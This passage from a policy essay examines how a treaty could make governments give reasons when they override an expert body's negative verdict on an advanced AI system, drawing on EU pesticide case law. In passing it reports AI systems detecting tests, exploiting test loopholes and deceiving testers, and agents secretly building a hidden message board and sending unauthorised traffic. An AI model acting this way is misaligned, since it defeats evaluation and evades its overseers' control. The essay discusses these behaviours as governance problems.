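The same votes let the system go ahead under one rule and stop it under the other two. It makes no difference which side has nine votes, because neither has 11. No state has to give reasons, whether the system goes ahead without a decision or stops because too few states wanted it.

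Under the simple stopping rule, the supporters could proceed by winning over two of the three abstaining states. Under the two-thirds rule, they would need all three and two of their opponents.

The result also depends on how the votes are counted. If the states counted only votes for and against, nine would be a majority of 17. The larger side would then win under either simple rule, and the default would matter only in a tie. The two-thirds rule would still stop the system, because proceeding would require 12 votes.

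Real governments would adjust their votes to the rule. If the default is to proceed, a government that privately wants the system can abstain and tell voters it never supported the system. If the default is to stop, it has to vote for the system in public. The example therefore shows how the rule affects a fixed set of votes and does not predict how states would vote.

American proposals differ on whether AI development should continue or stop by default. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the US government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Otherwise, developers could proceed. In the AGI project that Hastings-Woodhouse describes, staff would have to stop at each checkpoint until the board let them continue.

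### Whether adequate reasons are hard to produce

The duty to give reasons becomes important once 14 of the 20 states want to go ahead, because they would have to answer the experts. The evidence on alignment is easier to dispute than most evidence in toxicology. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that testing a model reliably before release had become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, adds that an evaluation can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one.

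A government could therefore find something to criticise in almost any negative verdict. If the model had deceived its testers in a staged office scenario, the government could call the scenario artificial, much as SCAN criticised the Danish laboratory's method in *Pfizer*.

The government could also easily find scientists to make the criticism. Kalkar and colleagues report that there are few qualified evaluators and that many of them work for the leading developers as employees or contractors. A developer could give the government a rival report by first-rate researchers who knew the model better than the international body did. As in the bisphenol A case, judges could check whether the report addressed the verdict, but would struggle to tell which side was right.

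Stephenson's idea that the effort of explaining screens out weak proposals is little help here, because governments may want the most powerful AI enough to make that effort. Officials could also reduce the effort by having an AI model draft 300 pages of justification in an afternoon.

The best answer to all this is to require proof of safety, so that unreliable tests count against the government that wants to proceed. If a model behaves well but may have detected that it was being tested, nobody has shown that it is safe. The rival report would then have to establish that the system was aligned, not just point out flaws in the body's tests. The judges in the cypermethrin case applied this kind of rule when they required proof that the Commission's measures to reduce the risk would work.

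The same rule would apply if a government accepted that a system was misaligned but argued that the developer could keep it isolated. In the OpenAI incident, the company wiped a message board that its agents had secretly been using and rebuilt the service that hosted it. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the agents built a new board within days of the tests resuming. A court could ask for evidence that the next barriers would hold.

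A strict burden of proof has a serious drawback, however, because it might prevent any powerful system from going ahead. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. Governments would object that the experts were demanding zero risk. Setting a tolerable level of risk in the treaty could address that objection. US nuclear regulators, for example, require a reactor's designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. But nobody has a reliable way to calculate such a figure for the loss of control over an AI system.

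Governments might also avoid the scientific dispute by accepting that the system is dangerous but arguing that a hostile country will build a similar one within months, so it is better to have it first. If the treaty allows such strategic reasons, judges will have little to review, since they cannot know how far a rival's secret programme has got. If the treaty forbids them, governments may refuse to sign it or may invent scientific objections to hide their real motive. I would be surprised if the major powers accepted a ban on such reasons, and without one this premise is weak.

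### Whether the states can publish their reasons

A government that explains why a system's containment is adequate may have to describe how the containment works, which would help anyone trying to break it, possibly including the system itself. Developers will also claim that their training methods are trade secrets.

Kalkar and colleagues would disclose the information in tiers. The company, the oversight body and any court or regulator that needed to enforce corrections would get the full report. The public would get a statement of what the evaluators had tested, the overall result and its limitations. An arbitration authority would settle disputes over evaluators' access to information. If a company still withheld something important, the evaluators could formally find that the evidence was insufficient, so the company would gain nothing by hiding a bad result.

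Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that governments should be able to classify a record's contents but never its existence. Anyone who withheld part of a record would have to give a reason and say how long it would stay withheld.

These arrangements could give judges enough information to review a decision, provided they asked for the confidential file, which the General Court failed to do in the cypermethrin case. The arrangements would be less useful to a citizens' group, which could hardly challenge an argument it was not allowed to read. Voters might learn only that 14 governments "considered the containment measures sufficient".

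The political effect would then depend mainly on the verdict itself. A newspaper can quote one plain sentence from the experts without knowing how the containment works, but it would have nothing to quote from a heavily redacted verdict. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies, but according to Kalkar and colleagues, tensions over publishing the findings already threaten the evaluators' independence.

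### Who would sue

Under the EU's usual test for standing, hardly any member of the public could sue, because a system that escaped human control could harm everyone alike. The developer would have no reason to sue, because the decision would be in its favour.

The treaty could give every member state the right to sue. Some outvoted states would have a motive, but they might depend on the developer's home country for computer chips or military protection. Suing an ally over its most valuable technology would also be awkward. The treaty could let civil society organisations sue too, but they would need access to the evidence and protection against large legal bills.

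Rival developers might also challenge an override in court. A company that had halted its own system after a negative verdict would lose customers if a competitor got permission to proceed, and it would have the money and expertise to sue, which pesticide campaigners usually lack. But it might want the override to stand if it expected to need one for its own next model.

The treaty could send every override to the court automatically before it took effect, so that review would not depend on a plaintiff. The expert body could explain its findings to the judges without becoming a party to the case, which would avoid most of the problems of letting an agency sue. I think this is the best solution, although states would give up a good deal of control by agreeing to it.

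### Whether a court could rule before the harm

The *Pfizer* and cypermethrin judgments came roughly four years after the decisions they reviewed. By then, an AI system could be obsolete or could already have done damage. Even people with full access can be slow to recognise a danger. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, they did not understand its significance until an audit in July.

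Annulment would also do little if the developer had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Even if a court treated the permission as if it had never existed, it could not delete the copies people had downloaded.

Automatic review would solve the timing problem if the system had to wait for the judgment and the judges had a fixed deadline. But a state impatient to proceed would then have a reason to leave the treaty. Rost points out that countries can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 90 days' notice, as North Korea showed in 2003. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, depends for enforcement on the UN Security Council, whose permanent members can veto action against their allies. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, years after the violations.

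Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium, but Rost argues that AI capabilities have no physical equivalent to measure. A court reviewing a verdict on AI would be uncertain about the facts and about whether the losing state would obey.

The EU's court has real authority over its members. It could annul a decision to allow a dangerous system onto the European market, but it could not stop an American or Chinese company from training one at home. According to Uuk, EU leaders have hoped that a global agreement will be easier to reach since the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. There is no agreement yet, and no international court that could enforce one.

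National courts are a more realistic option. Each state could write the duty into its own law so that its judges could block an override. The American judge in the emergency contraception case gave orders to a federal agency, but only about 16 months after the override. Judges would probably be much more reluctant to second-guess a president who said national security required a particular AI system.

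### Whether losing would hurt those who decided

Overriding experts on pesticides or medicines has done modest political damage, but AI may matter more to voters. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report in which voter surveys suggest that concern about AI and data centres contributed to the Democrats' victory. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% of Americans supported mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if the standards slowed development.

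That is better evidence of a political penalty than anything in the European record, but it is still indirect. Someone may vote against a party over a data centre near her home without caring what a panel of alignment researchers thinks. Surveys may also exaggerate the penalty, as they do with corruption.

An override that seems to succeed could benefit the politicians responsible. If a system goes ahead despite a negative verdict and nothing terrible happens for a year, they can call the experts alarmist and will find the next override easier. The experts may still have been right, because a system with a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster will usually cause none. If a disaster does happen, it will be too late for the threat of blame to prevent it.

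Rosenbacke and colleagues sensibly propose naming a person responsible for every decision. Any later review would judge how that person made the decision, whatever the outcome. Someone who ignored a warning without giving a written reason would be at fault even if the decision turned out well. But they accept that a record creates no accountability unless it can lead to consequences. In a vote by 14 governments, each minister could also blame the other 13.

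They also hope that investors and customers will avoid companies that cannot say who would stop a dangerous system, but concede that this will not happen automatically. A government that wanted the system for its army would care little what investors or customers did.

The surest penalty for giving inadequate reasons is losing the decision. If an override has no effect until a court approves it, a government with inadequate reasons cannot go ahead with its AI system, even if its voters are indifferent. The treaty then depends much less on public anger, but it works only if the government obeys the court.

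### The democratic objection

The more effectively the treaty protects a negative verdict, the closer it comes to letting unelected experts decide. Under the two-thirds rule in the example, seven states could block a system that the other 13 wanted. The *Pfizer* judges held that scientific legitimacy was not enough to justify exercising public authority, and their point applies at least as strongly here.

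A finding that a system is not "safely" aligned includes a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Someone dying of a disease that AI might help cure could reasonably accept more risk than a healthy safety researcher would. Hastings-Woodhouse tries to confine her board to technical safety but admits that no clear line separates technical safety from strategy. The experts may also share a narrow outlook. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers who worry about an ideological "monoculture", because many evaluators belong to the same social and professional circles as the developers' staff.

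Experts have a further reason to be too cautious. People will blame them if they clear a system that then causes a disaster, but if they hold up one that would have sped up the discovery of a new antibiotic, the patients who die in the meantime will probably never know about the delay.

But voters would not make the decision without a treaty either. Rost points out that AI companies design their own voluntary safety commitments, define the risks and judge whether they have met their own standards, all without democratic authorisation. The governments that override a verdict would also not represent everyone at risk. If 14 states approved a system and lost control of it, people in the other six states and in countries outside the treaty could suffer as much as citizens of the 14.

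Politicians could keep more of the decision by setting the acceptable level of risk in advance and asking the experts only whether a system meets it. A government that wanted to proceed with a system that exceeded the limit would then have to argue openly for a higher limit for every developer, which would make it harder to favour one company. But nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to apply a numerical limit. Until they can, the experts will have to use their own judgment about what is acceptable, and elected governments have a good claim to be able to overrule them.

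The two-thirds rule respects that claim while making an override difficult. The states could also let a negative verdict expire after six months unless the experts renewed it based on new tests. This would prevent a small group of experts from blocking a technology indefinitely with one old report, but a government in a hurry would still have to wait or persuade 13 others.
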